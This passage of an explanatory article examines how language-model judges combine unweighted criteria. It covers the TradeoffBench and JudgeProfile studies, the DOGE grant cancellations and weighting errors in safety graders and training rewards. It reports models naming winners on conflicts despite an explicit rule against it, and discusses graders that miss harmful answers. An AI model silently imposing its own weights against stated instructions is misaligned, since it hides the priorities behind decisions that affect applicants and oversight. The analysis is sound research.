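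An analyst who tests only one pair of products cannot tell a higher b from a higher weight on quality. To separate them, the analyst has to vary price and quality independently and include b in the fitted formula. Repeating the choices with different introductory text would then show whether the estimated weights change.

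## Overall verdicts given without stated weights

Many prompts list criteria without weights and ask a model which of two options is better overall. Omitting the weights is harmless if one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, because it then wins with any positive weights. If each option is better on some criterion, the winner depends on the missing weights.

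### Criteria that leave the winner open

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B makes one short recommendation. The table shows their scores on four criteria with two different weightings, each a complete list of weights.

| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
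|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Result | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The four criteria are compatible with both weightings, so they do not determine a winner, even though everyone agrees on the scores.

A cautious judge would name a winner only if every permissible weighting gives the same one. Let xⱼ be A's score minus B's on criterion j. The judge finds the lowest and highest values of

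Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

over all permissible weightings. A wins if the lowest value is above zero, and B wins if the highest is below zero. Otherwise the judge should withhold a verdict.

For the two policies in the earlier example, A's lead is 62w − 32 points, where w is the weight on cost-effectiveness. If the department permits any w from 0.4 to 0.6, the lead runs from −7.2 to 5.2, so neither policy wins across the whole range. If it permits only 0.55 to 0.7, the lead runs from 2.1 to 11.4 and A wins. Only the two ends of each range need checking because the lead is linear in w. With more criteria, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lowest and highest leads.

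The rule comes from robust ordinal regression, a branch of decision analysis. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines one option as "necessarily preferred" to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits what the decision-maker has said, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one. Narrowing the set of permissible value functions can settle more comparisons without reversing any already settled. But someone has to choose the narrower set, and readers should be able to see that choice. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that depends on an undeclared choice of this kind.

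### Six models and a forbidden count

To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers are correct (66 is larger than 11), but A is too long and B leaves out a required fact. The set has 1,345 pairs with a conflict like this, 2,566 in which one answer dominates, and 289 in which the answers are equal.

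The main test left out the answers, so the models could not misread them. Each prompt compared A and B only through five entries, each showing that A was better, B was better or the two were equal. The prompt instructed the models to report every conflict as undetermined and not to assume weights, set priorities or go with the majority of the criteria.

Six open models, running without reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict, and they still named winners on the pairs with one. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B to see whether each model would choose the same option.

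| Model | Conflicts where it named a winner | Conflicts where it chose the same answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

All 577 stable choices matched the majority rule that the prompt had forbidden, favoring the answer that was better on more criteria. None came from the 518 conflicts in which each answer won the same number of criteria. A rule that always follows the criterion in one fixed position would have matched at most 441 of the 577 choices.

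For pass/fail criteria, counting wins is the same as weighting every criterion equally. This is the extreme case, k = 1, of the equal-start model from the discussion of splitting. The match between win counting and the models' answers does not prove that the models count wins internally. The 577 choices also involve only 282 different pairs, because several models often made the same choice.

Position explains many of the unstable verdicts. In 766 conflicts, GLM chose the answer labelled A in both orders. Mistral named a winner only when the answer with more wins was also labelled A, so it never chose the same answer in both orders.

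These prompts told the models not to decide. When the same six models were simply asked which answer was better, with a tie allowed, they picked a winner in 97% to 100% of a separate set of 895 conflicts. No single weighting fitted all of any model's choices until the researchers discarded 13% to 32% of them, depending on the model. The position of the answers probably explains part of this inconsistency too.

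### Reasoning models and full answers

Reasoning almost eliminated the errors when the prompt stated the rule. Pan and colleagues tested three models on every possible combination of five entries, in three formats and both orders. With reasoning on, the models named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got all 3,402 judgments without a conflict right, so they were not answering "undetermined" every time. In one of the two errors, EXAONE's response identified a four-to-one conflict but still named the majority's winner.

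Better reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but it cannot recover weights the prompt leaves out. In the next test, GPT-6.1-sol received the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the prompt stated the rule, the model never named a winner. When the prompt did not specify the trade-offs and allowed both an explanation and a verdict of "undetermined", it named a winner 176 times out of 400.

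In 52 of those 176 cases, GPT-6.1-sol stated the trade-off behind its verdict, most often that one answer met more criteria. In 119 cases (29.8% of the 400), it stated none, so a reader could not tell which priorities had decided the result. The other 5 cases were ambiguous.

How often the model named a winner depended heavily on the count.

| Criteria won by each answer | Judgments | Share with a winner |
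|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

Whenever the count was uneven and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, which happened 166 times, it chose the answer with more wins.

The tasks were artificial, and the model was more open about its reasons on ordinary requests. Pan and colleagues took 73 pairs of chatbot responses for which four human raters agreed on which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. When given no rule, GPT-6.1-sol found a conflict in 37 judgments and named a winner in 36 of them. It stated a trade-off in 29 of those 36 and did not state one in 6.

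Stating the rule stopped GPT-6.1-sol from naming a winner when it recognised a conflict, but did not help it recognise conflicts. In 16 of the 45 judgments where all four raters saw the same conflict, it still named a winner because one response dominated in the model's own scores.

### Changing the winner by dividing a criterion

If a judge picks the option that is better on the most criteria, whoever writes the list can change the winner by splitting a criterion, even though the options stay the same. Suppose Option A is better on cost-effectiveness and Option B is better on fairness, so they tie 1–1. Splitting fairness into regional fairness and fairness between income groups gives B a 2–1 win if B is better on both. Someone who prefers A could then split cost-effectiveness into set-up costs, running costs and results, and A would win 3–2 if it is better on all three.

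This is an inference from the TradeoffBench results, because Pan and colleagues did not split any criteria. They compared different pairs of answers, and their criteria were separate requirements. If GPT-6.1-sol treated the parts of a split criterion as separate requirements, splitting one of the criteria in a one-against-one conflict into two would raise the share of judgments with a winner from about 5% to 66%, and splitting it into four would raise that share to about 96%.

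The effect could be larger than splitting bias in stated weights. If k is 0.4, splitting one of two criteria into two parts raises its total weight by 0.07. Purely counting criteria would raise it by 0.17, from a half to two thirds. Counting also ignores the size of the differences, so two tiny advantages in fairness would outweigh a very large one in cost-effectiveness. But TradeoffBench used only pass/fail criteria, and a model may be more sensitive to size when it has scores from 0 to 100.

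Dixit and Hosseini divided the points for their rubric items among the parts, but an overall verdict without weights has no points to divide. Removing duplicates would not solve the problem either. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that deletes criteria with identical wording, since a judge may count them several times. It keeps criteria that are only similar, partly because several roles naming the same concern can be a sign that it matters. It would keep every part of a split criterion because the parts are worded differently.

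A direct test could adapt the splitting experiment proposed earlier by giving the judge two options and asking for a winner instead of weights. If the winner changes with the number of parts a criterion is split into, the judge is counting criteria or doing something similar.

### Estimating weights from choices

A model that gives only overall verdicts states no weights, but a researcher can estimate the weights that best explain its choices. Asking the model for its weights is easier but less reliable. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models often misstated the cost trade-offs implied by their own clinical decisions.

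Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated weights for LLM judges from a collection of 50,013 pairs of responses. Each of 21 judges chose the better response in every pair. In separate prompts, it also compared the two responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted the formula

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ

Here P is the probability that the judge prefers response A. The number dⱼ is 1 if the judge finds more of quality j in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its answer is unclear or changes with the order of the responses. The constant b is the judge's general leaning towards A or B.

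Suppose a judge has a weight of 1 on detail and 0.4 on conciseness, and b is 0. If A is more detailed and B more concise, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the judge prefers A 65% of the time. A judge with the two weights reversed prefers A only 35% of the time, although the differences between A and B are the same.

The study found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. This figure covers 19 judges and only the comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Without that filter, judges agreed on qualities no more often than on winners. Agreement was also much lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

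The fitted weights were stable for each judge, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 between two halves of the data. The average correlation between judges was only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Fitting all the judges' choices to the same majority view of the qualities lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.575, so differences in how judges perceive the responses do not explain why their weights differ.

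The formula predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Since dⱼ records which response has more of a quality but not how much more, each weight depends on the typical gap between responses in the collection, and a quality on which responses differ more widely may get a larger weight. The 87 qualities also overlap, so "depth", "detail level" and "explanatory depth" probably share influence that one of them would have in a shorter list.

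The same approach gives values in money when price is one of the criteria. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for features such as a view or a higher floor. Most models valued a view less than the people in an earlier study did. Every model also leaned towards either option A or option B regardless of what the options contained, so the formula again needs the constant b.

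Cao and colleagues also replaced the judges' implicit weights. They kept each judge's comparisons of the qualities and fitted new weights to reference verdicts, most of which came from people. Average agreement with new reference verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

Listing the most important qualities in the prompt was a less direct remedy. It raised agreement for all four judges tested, but the implicit weights of one, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further from the target. A list of criteria specifies what to consider but not how much each item counts, so the judge still has to set the weights.

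### The same model in different settings

Implicit weights can also change with the task a model is working on when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, including deaths averted, sums of money and animals saved. The models chose either with no particular task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each setting, the researchers fitted a value to every outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero.

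The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed much more. The highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the lowest for money against human life. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three settings.

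Some of the 2.47 must be noise, because the highest of five uncertain estimates will always exceed the lowest. But ordinary variation between prompts is unlikely to explain all of it. In a related test, where models ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly affected 37% of Llama-3.3-70B's comparisons, while rewording the prompt affected 10%.

A change this large would easily reverse a close decision. If the ratio of the two weights in the policy example varied by a factor of 2.47, centered on equal weights, the weight on cost-effectiveness would range from 0.39 to 0.61. Option B would win by 7.9 points at one end of that range, and Option A by 5.9 at the other. A department that estimates a model's weights from chat prompts should therefore repeat the test in the kind of document the model will write.

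Trhlik and colleagues do not determine the cause. The models' priorities may differ between settings, or the models may be predicting what the reader of a news article or a Reddit post expects.

### Getting the weights from people

The alternative is to ask the people whose priorities should count to state limits instead of exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two AI systems on four criteria and then chosen an overall winner. No language model took part in the judging. Dominance alone settled 78.0% of the comparisons.

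The researchers then allowed any weighting that gave each criterion between 0.2 and 0.4. If one system is better on three criteria and worse on the fourth, its lead is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it wins. If it is better on two criteria, worse on one and tied on one, its lead can fall to 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so there is no verdict. These limits raised the share of settled comparisons to 80.5%. In a second version, the criterion for trust, ethics and safety could weigh up to 0.55, so there was also no verdict when that criterion alone opposed the other three.

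The extra verdicts were less reliable than those from dominance, contradicting the person's own overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9%. Using other people's scores increased contradictions far more. In another collection, dominance contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of three other raters' scores for the same comparisons.

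People who find it hard to state limits on the weights can compare examples instead. If someone prefers A to B, that rules out every weighting that gives B the higher total.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used this method to learn what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. The 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, compared pairs of possible results for the whole system. One result might offer 9.7 extra years of life per donor heart and the other 10.4, with differences on five other objectives. An algorithm chose each question to shrink the remaining set of weightings quickly, and participants needed about 40 comparisons on average. The questions showed actual outcomes, so participants could judge the size of each gap.

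| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
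| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each participant then answered ten more questions, which Zilberstein and colleagues used to test whether a language model could predict people's choices better than the weights did. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and these explanations could have revealed priorities that a weighted sum misses. Three models received these participants' earlier answers and explanations.

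| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also received the person's weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Weighted sum for clear cases, language model with weights for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The weighted sum correctly predicted only four more of the 130 answers than the best language model result, a gap that could easily be chance. It predicted twelve more than the best model working alone. Two of the three models were small, so a stronger one might do better. Still, all three predicted more accurately when given the person's weights, and none did better than simply applying those weights.

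## When the distortions change a policy or oversight decision

An error in a score or weight changes a decision only if it is large enough to put a different option first. The size required depends on the options, and an analyst can calculate it without knowing how biased the judge is.

### Finding the error that changes the winner

Take one criterion, j. Let dⱼ be A's score minus B's on that criterion, and let M be A's average lead on all the others, using their relative weights. If the weight on criterion j changes and the other weights keep their proportions to one another, A's total lead is

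wⱼdⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)M

The two options tie when

wⱼ = M / (M − dⱼ)

This is the flip threshold. If A leads on both criterion j and the average of the others, or trails on both, changing this weight alone cannot change the winner.

In the policy example, A leads by 30 points on cost-effectiveness and trails by 32 on fairness, so A wins only if the weight on cost-effectiveness exceeds 32/62, or 0.516, just above equal weights. If B's fairness score were 50 instead of 72, A would trail by only 10 points on fairness, and the threshold would drop to 10/40, or 0.25. A would then win by 10 points with equal weights, and B could win only if the weight on cost-effectiveness fell by more than half.

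The same thresholds show how strong each distortion would have to be. The table starts from equal weights.

| Distortion | Changes the winner if B scores 72 on fairness | Changes the winner if B scores 50 on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compression | Fairness keeps less than 94% of its differences | Cost-effectiveness keeps less than a third of its differences |
| Anchoring | Someone suggests 0.9 for cost-effectiveness and the anchoring index is above 0.04 | Someone suggests 0.1 and the index is above 0.63 |
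| Splitting, with k at 0.4 | The list splits cost-effectiveness into two parts | Never, however many parts fairness has |
| Splitting, with equal weight for every item | The list splits cost-effectiveness into two parts | The list splits fairness into four or more parts |
| Range insensitivity | The weights stay equal after the gap in cost-effectiveness grows by more than 7% | The weights stay equal after the gap shrinks to less than a third |

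In the last row, equal weights were right for the old gap, but the scores refer to the new one. With B at 72, every distortion in the table can change the result at a strength that researchers have found in people or models. With B at 50, anchoring in the typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6 (Vaccaro) does not change the result.

Testing one weight at a time can make a result look safer than it is. Suppose four criteria have equal weights and option A's leads over option B are 20, 10, −10 and −12 points, so A wins by 2 points overall. If only one weight is changed and the others are rescaled to keep the sum at 1, the smallest change that makes B win is cutting the first weight from 0.25 to just under 0.17. But B also wins if the first two weights fall by 0.04 each and the other two rise by 0.04 each. Splitting and equalising biases change all the weights together, so an analyst should apply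 the whole distortion and recalculate the totals.

The environmental knowledge platform Oppla recommends asking an AI system at what values the preferred option changes, which can be calculated. It advises against asking whether the results are robust to changes. Robustness depends on how much variation is acceptable, which is for the decision-makers to decide.

### Rankings and pass marks

Many decisions compare each option with a fixed standard instead of with the other options, so a constant shift in the scores can change the result. If the pass mark is 60, A and B both pass with totals of 60 and 61. A judge that scores everything two points too low fails both, although their order stays the same.

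A biased judge can greatly change how many applications pass. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, 69% of applications should pass a mark of 60. A judge that is 5 points too harsh would pass 50%, and one 13 points too harsh would pass 21%. A 13-point shift is realistic, since Sunkavalli found one of about that size between two successive versions of Claude.

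Compression can also change a decision, even when it affects all the criteria equally. If a judge halves every score's distance from 50, a perfect 100 becomes 75, and no option can reach a pass mark of 80.

Funding the ten best proposals or rejecting the lowest half depends only on how the proposals rank, so raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the decision. A yes-or-no question has a pass mark even if nobody has stated a number, because the judge has to decide how much is enough for a yes.

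### Why the threat may be modest

A small bias can reverse only a close decision, so the option it wrongly favors is only slightly worse. If a distortion cuts A's lead over B by 3 points, it can reverse the choice only when A's true lead is under 3 points, so choosing B loses less than 3 points of total value. Many decisions aren't close. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment, failing to adjust properly to the range changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases, and replacing clinicians' weights with equal ones hardly affected the ranking of models on DistressBench.

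Research in psychology also suggests that exact weights often matter little. Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that weighted sums predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than human judges did, even when the weights were random apart from having the right sign. Equal weights did better still. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found that equal weights beat the average human judge in all five datasets he compared. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), in *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making*, explained that equal weights can even beat weights fitted to data, because fitted weights, unlike equal weights, pick up chance features of a small sample.

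These results depend on how the criteria are related. Suppose two criteria vary equally across the options and have a correlation of r. If the right weights are w and 1 − w, the correlation between the right totals and the totals with equal weights is

√((1 + r)/2) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r)

With right weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between the two criteria | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
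|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 |
| −0.9 | 0.50 |

Students who do well on one test usually do well on others, so almost any positive weights rank them similarly. But once an analyst removes the dominated options from a shortlist of policies scored on two criteria, any option that is better on one criterion is worse on the other. Equal weights can then give a very different ranking from the right weights. The psychologists could also check their predictions against later grades, whereas no later event will show how much fairness should have counted in a policy decision.

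Another argument for calm is that people have the same biases, so a model should be compared with the reviewers it would replace. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. Scores from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged over ten runs with varied prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same application was 0.24, so the model agreed with reviewers only slightly less than they agreed with each other.

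Gemma 3 27B was much worse than a member of the panel that made the final recommendations. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. Some of that gap may arise because panel members work from the same reviews. Gemma 3 27B is also a fairly small model from 2025, and a current model might do better.

### Why it may be serious

The limit on how much value a mistake can lose applies to the total for a single decision. In the example of A and B, wrongly choosing A lowers the total by only 1 point, but fairness falls by 32 points while cost-effectiveness rises by 30. If 100 councils made similar choices with their own panels, some would lean too far towards fairness and others too far towards cost-effectiveness. If they all used one model that undervalued fairness, they would all give up too much fairness for cost-effectiveness.

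The variance of the average error over n decisions is

σ²(shared) + σ²(separate) / n

where the first term covers errors that all the decisions have in common and the second covers errors that differ between them. If 100 panels set the weight on fairness with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the whole error comes from one model, it stays at 0.1.

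When funders share the same errors, a good proposal that one wrongly rejects is also rejected by the others. Suppose each of five funders wrongly rejects 40% of good proposals. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only about 1% of good proposals. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, all five will reject the same 40%.

The numbers can look more reliable than they are. In Deniz's test, one prompt produced a weight of 0.20 and another produced 0.08, but a reader who sees only the 0.20 has no reason to suspect that the prompt made a difference.

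Whoever writes the criteria can exploit these distortions by splitting a favoured criterion into parts or leaving out the ends of a scale. A human panel would probably object to weighting the same decision twenty times with slightly different lists, but a model will do it in minutes, and the writer can keep the version that gives the result they want. In a decision as close as A against B, even an honest person who tries several prompts may settle on one because its answer looks right. A department can guard against this by fixing the criteria and the prompt before anyone sees a total, and by keeping a record of every run.

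### Grants, contracts and rules

The best-documented public case involved a single criterion. In April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). The endowment's staff had already rated each grant's connection with subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as low, medium, high or "not applicable".

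Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked "not applicable". He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not consult the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps.

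The words "at all" set the threshold close to zero, so a slight connection counted as much as a central one. Scholarly merit had no weight. The endowment's staff had used a scale with several levels, and reducing it to two helped turn "not applicable" into "yes".

Human review had little effect. Nobody told the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He objected that some of them showed no connection with DEI, but DOGE staff rejected the recommendation to spare those grants. In May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful and blocked them (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court held DOGE responsible for them because it had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results (Ascher, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government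 by AI*, 2026).

A better prompt might not have saved many grants. Fox had also searched for words such as "equality" and "immigrants", and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. ChatGPT's answers may have mattered more as written justifications for the decisions than as their cause.

A British case from 2026 came closer to ordinary multi-criteria scoring. CRANE, a publicly funded network for cyber security research, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. The CRANE (2026) call for proposals listed seven criteria:

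- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the threat
- deliverability
- outputs and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

It gave no weights. It warned applicants that AI tools might help with the initial assessment, and promised that the award panel would decide the final ranking.

AI rejected half of the proposals in a UKRI-funded research grant call before any person had read them, Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to its article *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

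The call does not explain how a reviewer or a model should combine the seven criteria. If a model weighted them equally, research quality would have a weight of one seventh, while realistic or proportionate resources would count under both deliverability and value for money. It is unclear from the call whether CRANE wanted this.

Yusuf's results allow a rough estimate of the effect of rejecting half of the proposals based on a model's scores. Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average of the reviewers' scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the model's lower half would remove about 41% of the proposals in the reviewers' upper half and 31% of those in their top tenth. Random rejection would remove 50% of each. Yusuf suggests using such scores to reject the weakest proposals early, which is safer if few are rejected. If only the model's lowest tenth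 were rejected, about 3% of the rejected proposals would come from the reviewers' top tenth. CRANE may have used a more accurate model, and the reviewers' averages also contain errors.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), its advice to the main British funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Innovation and Research Caucus had already supported AI for administrative steps such as pre-screening but opposed it for peer review and final funding decisions. The CRANE case shows how hard this distinction is to apply, because a rejection during pre-screening is a final decision for the applicant.

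UKRI wants to halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031 and has announced eight changes from October 2026. One is a trial of weighted multi-criteria assessment, which would balance excellence against the aims of each funding scheme. Another will compare the conclusions AI would have reached on past applications with the decisions UKRI made. Success rates are falling, which *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) links to tighter budgets and to AI making applications easier to write.

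A trial on past applications puts no applicant at risk, but agreement with past decisions is an imperfect test of a model. Its training data may have included published details of the winning projects, or it may share the original reviewers' biases. UKRI could learn more by splitting the criteria in different ways, scoring the same applications each time, and checking whether the same projects win.

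Some funders give the model a smaller role in the decision. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, where an algorithm flagged apparently immature proposals for a human overseer to consider removing. The US health research agency ARPA-H uses models to organise and summarise submissions to one of its programmes, while human experts remain responsible for all evaluation, according to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*. A summary can still affect the experts' scores. If it describes the costs in detail but omits the evidence on fairness, the experts will know less about fairness and may give every option a similar score on that criterion.

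Losing applicants may find such effects hard to prove. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* mentions a bidder who dropped an argument of this kind, apparently for lack of information, in a US contract dispute decided in January 2026. The law firm suggests that bidders ask how much AI contributed to the evaluation.

Ascher reports that US agencies have also tried to use models to remove regulations, with very little human oversight. Ascher does not give the criteria or explain how the agencies combined them, so we cannot calculate what error would have changed the outcome.

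### The effect on people who see the model's answer

Officials usually make the final decision, and their judgment may correct the model's errors. Muhammad, Berntsson Svensson and Inayat (2026) tested a similar situation in *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering*. Participants ranked the features needed for two imaginary software projects, saw a model's ranking with its reasons, and could then revise their own. Most kept their original ranking. Whether the model's reasons sounded intuitive or analytical made little difference.

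Participants became more confident and felt that the task took less effort. Agreement from an independent source justifies extra confidence, but a model may share its reader's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. An official who gives fairness too little weight could become more certain of that weight after seeing a model do the same.

It probably matters whether people see the model's answer before or after they give their own. These participants had committed to a ranking before they saw the model's. An official who opens a spreadsheet already filled with the model's weights has no earlier answer to defend and may stay close to those weights. A simple precaution is to have officials write down their own weights first. A department could test whether this helps by showing half of its officials the model's weights before they write down their own and the other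 half afterwards.

### Graders and training rewards in AI oversight

Developers face the same problems when they use language models to check other models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of rubrics through model evaluation, training and safety work. Many of these rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, such as whether an answer contains dangerous instructions.

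Safety evaluations often pass or fail a model by comparing a measured rate with a limit. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are truly harmful, and the grader misses 20% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The grader will report a harmful rate of 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%. The model would then fail a limit of 2%, even though its true rate is 1%. A grader with the same miss rate but no false alarms would report 0.8%, and the model would pass.

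If people have checked enough of the answers, the developer can estimate the true rate as

(reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags and m is the share of harmful ones that it misses. Here that gives 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%. Rare harms make this correction difficult. If the developer estimates f from 500 harmless answers, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points from that source alone, almost as large as the rate itself.

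Comparing two models with the same grader is safer, because much of the error affects both. The comparison fails if the grader's mistakes depend on style, for example if it misses harmful answers more often when they are politely worded. The set-up also has to stay the same. In Xie and Alanwar's study, Gemma 4 flagged far fewer comments when it judged them in batches than when it judged them one at a time, so changing the batch size between two evaluations could look like an improvement in safety.

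Rubrics have a more lasting effect when they supply the reward in training. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the rubric items an answer satisfies, and training changes the model to increase that sum. A distorted weight therefore distorts what the model is trained to do.

A simple calculation shows how this can magnify an error. Suppose a developer can divide training effort between helpfulness and safety, and devoting a share e of the effort to either one produces a score of 100√e on it, so each extra bit of effort adds less. The developer maximizes the reward by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. The results below assume that the two qualities really deserve equal weights.

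| Weights in the reward (helpfulness, safety) | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Total with the right weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 71 | 71 | 70.7 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 83 | 55 | 69.3 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 97 | 24 | 60.6 |

Weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety lower the total only slightly but reduce safety by 16 points, which would matter a lot if safety had to reach 60. A rubric with three helpfulness items and two safety items, all weighted equally, would produce exactly this reward. Without diminishing returns, all effort would go to whichever quality earned more reward per unit of effort, and a tiny error in the weights could switch it from one quality to the other.

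Some systems that write rubrics split criteria automatically. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes items and then divides any item that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy. On one benchmark, this raised the average number of items from 7.4 to about 20.

To avoid counting similar items repeatedly, Shen and colleagues calculate how the items vary together and give less weight to those that overlap. Their method, called whitening, converts the items into uncorrelated combinations and weights those combinations equally.

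Whitening reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose one item becomes two, each varying as much as the original and neither correlated with the rest of the list. With equal weights, the pair adds between 1.41 and 2 times as much to the spread of the total as the single item did, depending on how strongly the two items are correlated. With whitening, the pair always adds 1.41 times as much. The correlation between two items also doesn't show how much either should matter, so whitening can reduce the weight of two important qualities just because good answers usually have both.

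Another step could harm safety more directly. To remove misleading items, the system discards those that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from a stronger one, GPT-4o. This makes sense for most kinds of quality, but if the stronger model is worse in some respect, such as being too willing to help with a dangerous request, the system could delete the item that would have revealed the problem.

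Shen and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers. The results suggest that choosing good items matters more than refining their weights.

| Rubric | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | Human preferences (about 10,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights from a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
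| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Using a poor rubric was worse than using none, and on JudgeBench it was worse than guessing. Changing the weights added at most 3.3 percentage points. These figures are for single comparisons, though. In training, the same small error biases thousands of updates in the same direction.

Training with the whitened rubrics raised the reward by up to 160% for one small model. A rising reward is poor evidence that the weights are right, because the reward is calculated with those weights. The trained models also improved on two separate benchmarks, which is better evidence. To detect a distorted weight, a developer should track each quality separately during training and check whether any falls while the total rises.

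### A checking procedure

The analyst should calculate the flip thresholds before running any checks, since a result that only a very large error could change needs little further work. For closer decisions, the following order makes sense because later steps rely on earlier ones.

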